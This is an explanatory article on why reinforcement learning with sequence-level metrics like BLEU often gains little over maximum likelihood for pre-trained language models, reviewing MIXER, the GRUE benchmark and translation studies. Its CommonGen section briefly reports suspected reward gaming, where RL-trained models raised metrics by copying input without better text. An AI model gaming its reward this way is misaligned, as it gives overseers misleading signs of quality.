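# Why reinforcement learning on sequence-level metrics often underperforms maximum likelihood for pre-trained language models

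## Maximum likelihood and expected reward as training objectives

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and generates text by choosing one probable piece after another. Developers have two main ways to train such a model to translate, summarise or answer questions. Maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) adjusts the network to give higher probability to outputs that people have written. Reinforcement learning (RL) on a sequence-level metric has the network generate its own outputs, scores each finished one, and adjusts the network to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Researchers who started from a pre-trained model have often found that RL gained little over MLE or did worse, even though RL trains directly on the metric later used to judge the system.

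Maximum likelihood and RL are both in everyday use. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training that makes a raw language model useful into supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning against human judgements, and RL with verifiable rewards on tasks whose answers can be checked. RL can evidently work on language models, so its weak record on metrics such as translation scores needs a more specific explanation, which has to start from the two objectives.

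### Maximum likelihood on references

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Let $x$ be an input, say a German sentence, and $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ an output of $T$ tokens. At each step the model, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$, produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the input and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole output is the product of the steps:

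$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the prefix, the tokens before position $t$. Such products shrink quickly with length, so a model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.8 gives a correct twenty-token sentence a probability of about 1%.

Pre-training consists of maximum likelihood on a very large body of general text, with no particular task in view: the model learns to predict the next token of whatever comes. Developers then continue with the same method on pairs $(x,y)$ from the task, where $y$ is a reference, meaning an output that a person wrote for that input. RL researchers call the same thing a demonstration. This second phase is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, describe as training a model to imitate expert behaviour. The loss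 to minimise over a set of references $D$, and its gradient (the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest), are

$$L_{\text{MLE}}(\theta)=-\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\Big],\qquad \nabla_\theta L_{\text{MLE}}=-\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\Big]$$

Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against this gradient. Each token of a reference contributes its own term, so a twenty-token reference contributes twenty terms. The prefix $y_{<t}$ in each term always comes from the reference, not from text the model generated.

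The term "pre-trained" has changed meaning over the years. In much of the older work on translation, it refers to a model already trained by maximum likelihood on the translation task itself, a phase better called a warm start. A base model that has seen only general text is a different starting point, and results from one do not necessarily apply to the other.

### Scoring a finished output

A sequence-level metric gives one score to a whole output. The two classic ones, BLEU and ROUGE, count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. BLEU, the standard metric in translation, computes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference for each $n$ from 1 to 4, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference, because otherwise a system could score well by producing only the few words most likely to match.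 ROUGE, which researchers use mostly for summaries, instead measures how much of the reference the output reproduces. ROUGE-2, for example, is the share of the reference's two-word runs that also occur in the output.

Take the reference "the committee approved the new budget on Friday" and the output "the committee passed the new budget on Friday". Seven of the output's eight single words match, five of its seven word pairs, three of its six triples and two of its five runs of four. The lengths are equal, so no penalty applies, and

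$$\text{BLEU}=\left(\tfrac78\cdot\tfrac57\cdot\tfrac36\cdot\tfrac25\right)^{1/4}=\left(\tfrac18\right)^{1/4}\approx 0.59$$

Papers usually multiply this score by 100, so they would report 59. ROUGE-2 is 5/7, or about 0.71. Replacing "passed" with "rejected" would leave both scores unchanged, an example of how loosely such metrics track meaning.

Researchers normally compute BLEU once over a whole test set, pooling the n-gram counts from all sentences. RL needs a score for each output, so it uses a sentence-level version, and the training objective still differs slightly from the evaluation metric. Rewards that don't use n-grams can come from a neural network trained to predict which of two texts people prefer, or from a program that checks whether a final answer is right.

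When the reward is BLEU or ROUGE, RL uses the same references as maximum likelihood, because these metrics score an output by comparing it with a reference. RL grades the model's outputs against the references instead of training the model to copy them, but it gets no extra human information from them.

### Expected reward and its gradient

Write $r(x,y)$ for the score. RL maximises the expected reward, the average score of outputs that the model itself samples:

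$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb E_x\sum_{y}p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

Expected reward can't be treated like an ordinary loss for two reasons. It sums over every possible output, and with a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{40}$ outputs of ten words. The metric also counts matches in discrete text, so it has no derivative with respect to the text. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced REINFORCE for networks with random units, and this method avoids both problems.

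The parameters enter $J$ only through the probabilities, so for one input the gradient is $\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y\mid x)$. The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$, and hence $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$. Substituting this turns the sum back into an average over the model's own samples:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

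The gradient of the expected reward is an average over the model's outputs, so it can be estimated by sampling. The training program samples an output, scores it, computes $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ as it would for a reference output, and multiplies by the score, without ever differentiating the metric. Methods that do this are called policy gradient methods, where "policy" is the RL term for the model's rule for choosing what to write.

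If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the recipe as it stands pushes up the probability of every output the model happens to draw, bad ones included, and relies on good ones being pushed harder. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline $b$, typically an estimate of the average score, from the reward. This does not change the average of the gradient, as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled output:

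$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

It does reduce the noise of the estimate, which with one sample per input is considerable.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives a common formula for the two training rules, in which each is a weighted sum of terms $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$. They differ in where the text comes from and in the weights. Maximum likelihood uses the reference text with every weight equal to 1, while REINFORCE uses a sample and gives all of its tokens the same weight, $r-b$.

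Suppose the reference continues "the committee" with "approved", and the model gives "approved" a probability of 0.5, "passed" 0.3 and "rejected" 0.2. Suppose also that it always completes the rest of the sentence as the reference does. One step of maximum likelihood moves the raw scores behind these three probabilities in the proportions +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. Under RL, a sample with "approved" gets a BLEU of 1 and the other two get about 0.6, so the average reward, which is the natural baseline, is 0.8. If the model draws "passed", the reward minus the baseline is −0.2, and the step is +0.10, −0.14 and +0.04. This lowers the score of "passed" but raises that of "rejected", because "rejected" was not the word drawn. The expected step over all three possible draws is +0.10, −0.06 and −0.04, which is one fifth of the maximum likelihood step.

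Later algorithms keep this core. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which makes several updates from each batch of samples and removes the incentive to push the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for each input, 64 in that work, and uses the group's mean score as the baseline, so it doesn't need a second network to predict one. GRPO then divides each score's difference from the mean by the group's standard deviation.

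### Where each objective leads

Suppose the model were flexible enough to represent any distribution over outputs, and training ran to the end. The two objectives would then lead to quite different models. To compare them one needs a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

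which is zero when $q$ and $p$ agree and positive otherwise. The maximum likelihood loss equals $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$ plus a constant that the model cannot influence, where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of references. Its optimum is therefore a copy of that distribution. If six translators in ten would render a sentence one way and four another, the ideal model does the same, six times in ten and four times in ten.

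Unlike maximum likelihood, expected reward does not train a model to match the proportions of outputs in the data. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the optimum puts all the probability on the best-scoring output, or on several if they tie. Putting probability on any other output lowers the average reward.

The standard remedy is a KL penalty, a charge for moving the model's output distribution away from that of a fixed starting model $p_0$. The objective for one input becomes

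$$J_\beta(\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0)$$

with a coefficient $\beta$ that sets the price. Define a new distribution by reweighting the starting model, $p^*(y\mid x)=\frac1Z\,p_0(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

$$J_\beta(\theta)=-\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*)$$

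The first term is fixed and the second is largest when $p_\theta=p^*$, so the optimum is the starting model with each output's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then normalized. If the starting model gives an output zero probability, the optimum does too, however high its reward.

Suppose an input has three possible translations, A, B and C. Human translators choose them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and a metric scores them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model was trained by maximum likelihood and matches the human probabilities exactly.

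| Output | Score | Maximum likelihood | RL, β = 1 | RL, β = 0.1 | RL, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Expected reward | | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

With a large penalty for moving away from the starting model, RL barely changes the model, and the reward rises only slightly because of the penalty, not because the optimiser failed. With no penalty, the reward is as high as it can be, but the model gives zero probability to 70% of what the translators wrote, so its maximum likelihood loss is infinite. Each of these models scores poorly on the objective that the other does well on.

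Korbak and colleagues argue that the collapse onto one output is a defect of the RL objective itself and would happen even with a flawless reward and unlimited exploration. They cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which fluency or variety fell during such training. They also raise the objection that someone who wants a translation wants one good translation and has little use for a distribution over them. They answer that a full distribution lets a system report how unsure it is, and that a model's most probable output is often poor, so methods that weigh many candidates do better. This is a fair defence of diversity, but it does little to explain why RL should do badly on BLEU, where a system submits one translation per sentence and gets no credit for the others it might have written.

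By definition, the model that maximizes expected reward on the training inputs scores at least as high on average as the maximum likelihood model on those inputs. So if RL without a penalty scores lower than maximum likelihood on the metric it was trained on, either training did not get near the optimum or the improvement did not carry over to new inputs.

### The case against maximum likelihood, and MIXER

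Before today's large models existed, *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gave two reasons for switching small networks from maximum likelihood to RL.

One reason to train on expected reward instead of maximum likelihood is exposure bias. In maximum likelihood training, the model predicts each token from a human-written prefix, but in use it must continue its own output. A model that errs on one token in fifty will make at least one error in about 45% of its thirty-token outputs. From then on, it is continuing a text unlike any it was trained on, which makes further errors more likely. The other reason is a mismatch between loss and metric. The loss scores each next token separately, while the metric scores the finished sequence, and BLEU gives good scores to many outputs that get no credit from the loss. Sampling whole outputs and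 rewarding them with the metric addresses both problems.

However, Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE alone to converge in a reasonable time from a randomly initialised network. A random network spreads its guesses over the whole vocabulary, about 10,000 words at every position, whereas one of their networks effectively chose among about 50 after maximum likelihood training. Heidelberg University's *RL in NMT*, a blog post that discusses a 2018 study, reports that training neural machine translation models from scratch by RL alone had still not succeeded.

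The 2015 solution was a training schedule called MIXER, or Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce (cross-entropy is another name for the maximum likelihood loss). For summarisation, the network first trained by maximum likelihood for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. For the next 5 epochs, it kept the maximum likelihood loss on all but the last two words of each headline. It sampled those two words itself and was trained on them with REINFORCE, using the score of the finished sequence. REINFORCE was then applied to the last four words for 5 epochs, then the last six, and so on until it covered the whole headline. Translation used 25 initial epochs and steps of three words. A linear regression on the network's internal state supplied the baseline. By the end, the model was generating entire outputs from its own prefixes, as it would in use, but it had never had to generate a long stretch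 of text without a competent start.

Ranzato and colleagues tested the schedule on writing headlines from the first sentence of news articles (about 179,000 training pairs), translating talk subtitles from German to English (about 153,000 pairs), and captioning photographs (about 80,000 images). They compared it with plain maximum likelihood and with Data as Demonstrator (DAD), a method that sometimes feeds the model its own previous word during training but keeps the reference word as the target. All scores are for greedy generation, which takes the most probable word at each step.

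| Task and metric | Maximum likelihood | DAD | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captioning, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER scored highest on all three tasks, beating maximum likelihood by 1.4 to 3.2 points. On two of them, its greedy output also scored higher than the other methods did with beam search, a slower procedure that extends several partial outputs in parallel and picks the best at the end.

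DAD addresses exposure bias but keeps the word-level loss, so comparing it with MIXER gives some idea of which complaint about maximum likelihood mattered more. In translation, DAD captured 2.4 of MIXER's 3.0 points, so most of the gain there may have had little to do with optimising BLEU. In summarisation, DAD fell below maximum likelihood, so all of MIXER's advantage must have come from something else, plausibly the metric. DAD is an imperfect test, however, because it can teach the model to repeat itself. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference reads "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", but the next target is still "walk". A third alternative passed a weighted blend of the most probable words from step to step so that gradients could flow through the entire sequence. It did no better than maximum likelihood on translation and worse on the other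 two tasks, so exposure to the model's own predictions was not enough in that form either.

These networks were tiny by present standards, with 128 to 512 units in the recurrent layer. They had no general pre-training, and each learned its task from one modest data set. The maximum likelihood models that MIXER beat therefore left much room for improvement, and a three-point gain over them is weak evidence of how much room remains after a strong pre-trained model has been fine-tuned on good references.

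The gains were also specific to the metric used as the reward. On summarisation, maximum likelihood training gave a BLEU score of 8.16. MIXER's BLEU score was 9.32 when its reward was BLEU, but only 5.80 when its reward was ROUGE-2.

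## What "underperforms" means and what the direct comparisons found

*Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) makes the claim explicitly. Its appendix on related work states that "most RL approaches often underperform MLE especially with a pre-trained base model", but gives no citation for that sentence. Just before it, the appendix lists five papers that trained text generators on sequence-level metrics, including MIXER, but all five date from 2016 to 2018, before general pre-training became the normal starting point. The next sentence cites GOLD, which applies RL to human-written outputs instead of the model's own samples. GOLD did better than ordinary fine-tuning, which is, if anything, evidence against the claim. The paper's own experiments don't settle the matter because they compare ways of generating text from a finished model, not ways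 of training one.

The statement therefore looks more like common opinion than a measured result. *DeepTrans* (2025) names sources for this opinion in its short history of RL for translation: Choshen and colleagues, who pointed to the huge number of possible word choices and to sparse rewards, and a further analysis by Kiegeland and Kreutzer.

Ji and colleagues also complain that RL-trained models drift away from the distribution of human text, as shown by their high perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the maximum likelihood loss per token, so RL-trained models are almost certain to score worse on it than models trained to minimise that loss. A model can have higher perplexity and still translate or summarise better.

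### Three claims and two kinds of pre-training

"Underperforms" can mean at least three things. RL alone may reach a lower metric score than maximum likelihood when both start from the same model. RL may add little when it comes after maximum likelihood. Or RL may raise the score without producing text that people rate higher. The same experiment can support one of these claims and refute another. For example, if a translation model gains half a BLEU point from RL after a warm start, that is evidence that RL adds little, but also that it doesn't score lower than maximum likelihood.

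The starting model matters just as much, because "pre-trained" can describe a model trained only on general text or one that has also had a warm start on the task. The two methods are direct alternatives only when training starts from the general model, since a developer could then choose either. After a warm start, the model has already been trained on the task with maximum likelihood. The baseline is then usually the model as it was before RL, so RL can match it simply by not making the model worse.

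### The GRUE benchmark

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues tested both situations in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022). They released a software library, RL4LMs, and a set of seven text-generation tasks, GRUE (General Reinforced-language Understanding Evaluation). For each task, they trained one generally pre-trained model in five ways: by maximum likelihood, by PPO, by their own variant of PPO, and by each of the two RL methods after maximum likelihood. They used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters for continuing film reviews and T5-base with 220 million for everything else. The standard RL runs included a KL penalty. Each RL run used a single reward, so a task with several candidate rewards had several RL runs.

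The new variant, Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO), is PPO with a restricted vocabulary. T5 picks each token from about 32,000 and GPT-2 from about 50,000, and Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected that so many options make RL unstable. NLPO keeps a second copy of the model and refreshes it only every few updates. At each position, NLPO finds the smallest set of tokens that together hold, say, 90% of the copy's probability. While the model samples outputs for training, every token outside that set has probability zero. Unlike the KL penalty, which ties the model to its starting point, this restriction ties it to a recent version of itself that has already learned something about the task.

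The summary table in the paper gives these verdicts, with human ratings for five of the seven tasks:

| Task | RL alone beats maximum likelihood: metrics | RL alone: human raters | RL after maximum likelihood beats maximum likelihood: metrics | RL after: human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film-review continuation (IMDB) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence from given words (CommonGen) | no | no | yes | no |
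| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Descriptions of table cells (ToTTo) | no | no | yes | yes |
| English–German translation (WMT16) | no | – | yes | – |
| Questions about stories (NarrativeQA) | no | – | yes | – |
| Everyday dialogue (DailyDialog) | yes | yes | no | no |

On the automatic metrics, RL alone beat maximum likelihood on two of seven tasks, and RL applied after maximum likelihood beat it on six. According to the paper's abstract, RL techniques are generally better than supervised ones at matching human preferences. That fits this table only if RL after maximum likelihood counts as RL.

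Both wins for RL alone have particular explanations. In the film-review task, the model has to continue a review as positively as possible, with no reference text to match, and the reward is a classifier's estimate of how positive the text is. Maximum likelihood can only imitate reviews labeled positive, and it raised the average sentiment score from 0.489 to 0.539. PPO alone reached 0.602, NLPO alone 0.611, and PPO after maximum likelihood 0.626. In the dialogue task, RL alone also beat the combination, which Ramamurthy and colleagues attribute to the combination starting from a weak maximum likelihood model.

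#### RL alone on CommonGen

RL alone can do very badly on CommonGen, a task in which the model receives a few words, such as "man", "throw" and "frisbee", and must write a sensible sentence that uses them all. The metrics include METEOR, which matches words with the references while allowing for variants and synonyms, and CIDEr, which gives more weight to distinctive phrases. The scores below come from the official test set.

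| Training | ROUGE-2 | METEOR | CIDEr | Given words used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 0.016 | 0.203 | 6.2 | 91% |
| PPO alone, METEOR as reward | 0.091 | 0.220 | 7.3 | 80% |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.215 | 0.321 | 16.4 | 94% |
| Maximum likelihood, then PPO on METEOR | 0.234 | 0.327 | 16.8 | 98% |
| Maximum likelihood, then PPO on CIDEr | 0.224 | 0.316 | 15.5 | 96% |

PPO alone, with METEOR as its reward, raised METEOR by about a seventh as much as maximum likelihood did. NLPO alone, with CIDEr as its reward, did even worse, finishing with a CIDEr score of 4.0, which was below the model's score before any training. The KL penalty partly explains these results. If the starting model cannot do the task, a penalty for moving away from it pulls the trained model back towards bad text. Ramamurthy and colleagues found that RL on CommonGen and ToTTo then learned to repeat parts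 of the input, and adding a penalty for copying on CommonGen did not solve the problem. NLPO's short list has the same weakness, since a model that cannot do the task will exclude useful tokens.

The result was less one-sided for single-word matching. On the validation set, PPO alone with ROUGE-1 as its reward scored 0.537 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.503 for maximum likelihood. On ROUGE-2, which measures matching word pairs, it scored 0.093, compared with 0.175 for maximum likelihood. GRUE's overall verdicts average several metrics, most of which were not the reward for a given RL run, so a "no" in the summary table doesn't always mean that RL failed on its own reward.

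After a warm start, the gains on CommonGen were small and depended on the reward. Training with METEOR as the reward improved most scores, but training with CIDEr lowered the CIDEr score from 16.4 to 15.5.

#### Which tasks needed a warm start

Ramamurthy and colleagues list CommonGen, ToTTo and NarrativeQA as the tasks that need a warm start, and observe that RL from the general model works better where that model already has some ability. Google's standard T5 models learned from general text and from supervised tasks, including English-to-German translation and CNN/Daily Mail summarization. For those two of the seven tasks, the starting model had in effect already had a warm start, so "pre-trained on general text" is not quite accurate. Neither is on the list of tasks that need a warm start, but RL alone still failed to beat further maximum likelihood training on either.

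On summarisation, though, the paper is inconsistent, and the question is best left undecided. Its discussion of the results says RL tends to do better than supervised training on summaries and film reviews, but its summary table marks RL alone as worse on summaries, for both metrics and human raters. The table would be the better guide if all its conclusions rested on statistical analysis, as its caption says, but it also counts film reviews as a win for RL alone with human raters, which the paper's own significance test does not support. Raters gave NLPO 3.61 for sentiment and maximum likelihood 3.43, with a p-value of 0.40, and PPO's smaller lead had a p-value of 0.59.

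#### What the human raters found

For film reviews and CommonGen, three crowdworkers rated each of 100 outputs per model. On CommonGen their scores for coherence were:

| Training | Coherence |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 4.39 |
| Maximum likelihood, then NLPO | 4.25 |
| Maximum likelihood, then PPO | 4.14 |
| PPO alone | 2.84 |
| None (prompt only) | 2.15 |
| NLPO alone | 2.00 |

RL alone was far behind in both the metrics and the raters' judgments. The combination scored higher than maximum likelihood on the metrics but slightly lower with the raters. The raters' gap is borderline significant for PPO and well short of significance for NLPO, so it is safest to conclude only that raters saw no improvement. Ramamurthy and colleagues suspect reward gaming that the metrics did not detect.

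CommonGen is the only one of the five rated tasks where the metrics and the raters disagreed in this way. On film reviews, news summaries and table descriptions, raters also preferred the output of RL after maximum likelihood. For film reviews, the sentiment rating rose from 3.43 to 3.64 with PPO and 3.73 with NLPO, while coherence stayed about the same. However, the ratings are noisy, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points mean little. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree, was mostly between 0.1 and 0.25 for film reviews, and close to zero for maximum likelihood followed by NLPO on CommonGen.

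### Gains after a warm start

In GRUE, the combination gave a modest gain on nearly every task, and the same pattern appears in work on much larger training sets. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) used the Transformer, the network design that language models still use, rather than the small recurrent networks used in MIXER. The training data were 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and about 24 million for Chinese and English. The models had no general pre-training. Wu, Tian and colleagues first trained them on translation, then continued with REINFORCE, using BLEU as the reward, and averaged at least five runs of each setting.

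| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| Then RL on BLEU | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| Then RL and maximum likelihood mixed | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 |

RL by itself added 0.2 to 0.4 BLEU points. Minimising a weighted sum of the two losses, with a weight of 0.3 on maximum likelihood and 0.7 on RL, added 0.5 to 0.75 points. Larger weights on maximum likelihood brought no further benefit. So RL did not underperform maximum likelihood in any of the three directions.

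The gain from RL did not shrink steadily as the starting model improved. Wu and colleagues tested this for Chinese to English by adding text that existed in only one of the two languages and using translation models to generate the missing half. Maximum likelihood on all the data scored 26.13, and RL raised this to 26.73. That gain of 0.6 compares with 0.75 from the weaker starting model and about 0.3 in two intermediate cases. The extra text had a larger effect, raising the maximum likelihood score by 1.8 points without any RL.

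Wu and colleagues also note that an earlier Google translation system had gained BLEU from RL on English to French but not on English to German. Typical RL gains on translation in those years were evidently small enough that they could disappear with a different language pair.

*ReGen* (Dognin, Melnyk and colleagues, 2021) is a useful case for models that are pre-trained in both senses. It fine-tuned T5 for graph-to-text generation, the task of turning a set of facts into sentences. Each fact is a triple such as "Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw". The main data set, WebNLG+ 2020, has about 13,000 training examples. After maximum likelihood training, *ReGen* switched to self-critical sequence training, a form of REINFORCE whose baseline is the score of the model's own greedy output. This method reinforces a sampled sentence only if it scores better than what the model would normally have written.

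RL with METEOR as the reward raised the average BLEU of T5-large (770 million parameters) over three random seeds from 54.3 to 55.3. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.7, so that gain alone would not be very convincing. But chrF++, a metric that counts matching runs of characters and words, rose from 0.691 to 0.702 with a standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.003, and METEOR rose too. The maximum likelihood model already scored higher than every entry in the 2020 competition for this data set. On TekGen, a much larger data set with 6.3 million training pairs, RL raised test BLEU from 24.1 to 26.2.

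With T5-large, METEOR was also the best reward for raising BLEU. In single runs, it gave a BLEU of 56.3, compared with 55.6 when BLEU itself was the reward. The original argument for RL was that it optimises the evaluation metric directly, but here that was not the best way to improve the metric. With the smaller T5-base, using BLEU as the reward gave the higher BLEU.

The same method failed in the opposite direction, when T5-large had to extract facts from text on WebNLG+. RL lowered exact-match F1, the strictest accuracy measure, from 0.723 to 0.720, even though it was the reward. Dognin and colleagues suspect that the measure is too rigid to guide learning, because a nearly correct fact gets no reward. On TekGen, extraction improved by 0.004 on the test set but got worse on the validation set.

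Much of the WebNLG+ gain also came from subject categories in the training data. RL improved BLEU by 1.5 points in those categories and by 0.3 points in categories that appear only in the test set, such as films.

### How fair the comparisons are

A comparison of training methods should give each method the same information from humans, similar compute and similar tuning effort. The studies above mostly meet the first condition, because most of their rewards use the same reference texts as maximum likelihood.

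The film-review task is the exception. RL's reward came from a sentiment classifier trained on labelled reviews, both positive and negative, while maximum likelihood trained only on the positive ones. The same classifier then scored the results. This favours RL, but it does not explain the whole gap. In another run, Ramamurthy and colleagues trained the reward classifier on only 2,000 reviews and still scored the results with the original classifier. PPO reached 0.598, well above the 0.539 that maximum likelihood reached with 10,000 positive reviews, which are also harder to collect than labels.

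Computation is harder to equalise because RL has to generate each output token by token before it can learn from it, whereas maximum likelihood processes a whole reference at once. In GRUE's film-review task, PPO trained for 64,000 steps. If a step is one generated token, as the paper formally defines it, that is about 1,300 continuations of 48 tokens, each used five times. Maximum likelihood made ten passes through its 10,000 reviews. On CommonGen, by the same arithmetic, RL alone had 256,000 steps, or at least 12,800 short sentences. RL's poor result there could partly reflect short training, although a longer run might equally have led it to exploit the reward more.

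The tests of RL after maximum likelihood have the opposite bias. Wu and colleagues compared the RL model with the checkpoint it started from, so only the RL model had received extra training. A better control would continue maximum likelihood for just as long. Dognin and colleagues ran a comparison close to this with T5-base. Maximum likelihood gave an average BLEU of 52.1 after 5 passes through the data and 52.4 at its best checkpoint, after 11 passes. RL from the earlier checkpoint reached 52.8. Extra maximum likelihood training would therefore account for part of RL's gain, though perhaps not all of it, but these differences are within the variation between seeds. In the best single runs, RL also added less when it started from the later checkpoint (0.3 points, compared with 0.9 from the earlier one).

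Tuning may be the most serious problem, because RL is so sensitive to its settings. Using BLEU as the reward, Dognin and colleagues tried three learning rates, which set the size of each training step, on a T5-large model with a starting BLEU of 55.3. A rate of 0.000005 raised the score to 55.8, 0.00001 lowered it to 54.4, and 0.0001 made training collapse. A researcher who had tried only 0.00001 would have reported that RL underperforms maximum likelihood.

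Ramamurthy and colleagues had similar problems. Training often diverged when they left on dropout, a standard technique that randomly disables parts of the network and normally helps maximum likelihood. In translation, using different sampling methods for training and testing gave high rewards but low test scores. A negative result for RL can therefore mean that nobody found the right settings. Positive results can also mislead, because a method with more settings gives researchers more chances to pick one that did well by luck. Dognin and colleagues correctly used validation data to choose checkpoints, but they reported test scores when comparing six different rewards.

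### Translation with current models

By 2026, at least in translation, several developers routinely fine-tuned a large general model by maximum likelihood and then applied RL. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes this sequence for Google's Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Its RL reward combines several metrics, most of them neural networks that estimate translation quality, with the character-matching metric chrF as a minor component. *Index-Translate* (2026) follows the same order and uses GRPO for RL. Its reward combines xCOMET, a neural metric that compares a translation with the source and a reference, with judgements from one of Google's Gemini models.

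Routine use of RL is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because developers may keep a step that helps only slightly. But it does show that they no longer expect RL to make a model worse after a warm start.

Maximum likelihood training has changed as well. The fine-tuning data for *Index-Translate* include translations that frontier models had rewritten. *RL from Teacher-Model Refinement* (2025) fine-tuned its models on 400,000 sentence pairs per direction with translations by GPT-4o, then started every later method from the resulting checkpoints, which makes the comparison among those methods fair. But the references now come from a stronger model instead of human translators, so earlier results based on human references may not apply.

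*TAT-R1* (2025), a paper on translating technical terms, trained the model on the same data with RL and with maximum likelihood, and found that RL gave more stable results and generalised better. Its reward combined COMET, an earlier metric in the same family as xCOMET, with a check on whether key words were translated correctly. This result conflicts with GRUE's finding on RL alone, but the newer models can already translate before any task-specific training, which was the condition under which RL did better in GRUE.

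Now that BLEU is a marginal metric, RL can "underperform" in a new way, by scoring lower on BLEU after being trained to improve other metrics. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) reports that a system trained with RL to decide when to look up helpful material scored lower on BLEU than supervised baselines in every setting. The paper describes this result as expected. The reward consisted of COMET and language models' judgements, whereas supervised training on references favours wording close to the references. BLEU alone therefore cannot show which method worked better, because the two were trained for different objectives.

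RL can raise BLEU substantially when BLEU is part of the reward. When *TAT-R1* added BLEU to a COMET reward, BLEU rose from 22.3 to 25.1 for Chinese to English and from 36.1 to 41.0 for English to Chinese. Both runs used RL, so these differences don't measure a gain over maximum likelihood, but they suggest that policy gradients are strong enough to shift an n-gram metric in a modern model. Adding BLEU also lowered COMET and made some translations visibly worse.

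The closest recent counterpart to the older experiments is *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project on translation for 1,600 languages. After fine-tuning, the project applied RL with an average of BLEU and chrF++ as the reward. In the first attempts, the instructions followed a few narrow templates, and RL improved results on similar inputs but generalised poorly. A more varied set of instructions led to stable gains that carried over to other data. RL raised the n-gram reward in both cases, and the choice of training inputs made the difference. The GRUE tasks could not reveal this factor because each had a fixed data set. All of these recent results concern translation, so it remains unclear whether summarisation or graph-to-text generation would show the same change.

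## Sparse rewards and vanishing gradients

In GRUE, RL alone sometimes scored far below maximum likelihood on the metric it was trained to maximize. The usual explanation for such results is that the reward is sparse. "Sparse" can mean that the score comes only after the last token, or that nearly all the outputs the model would write for a given input get the same score, often zero. These two situations have different consequences.

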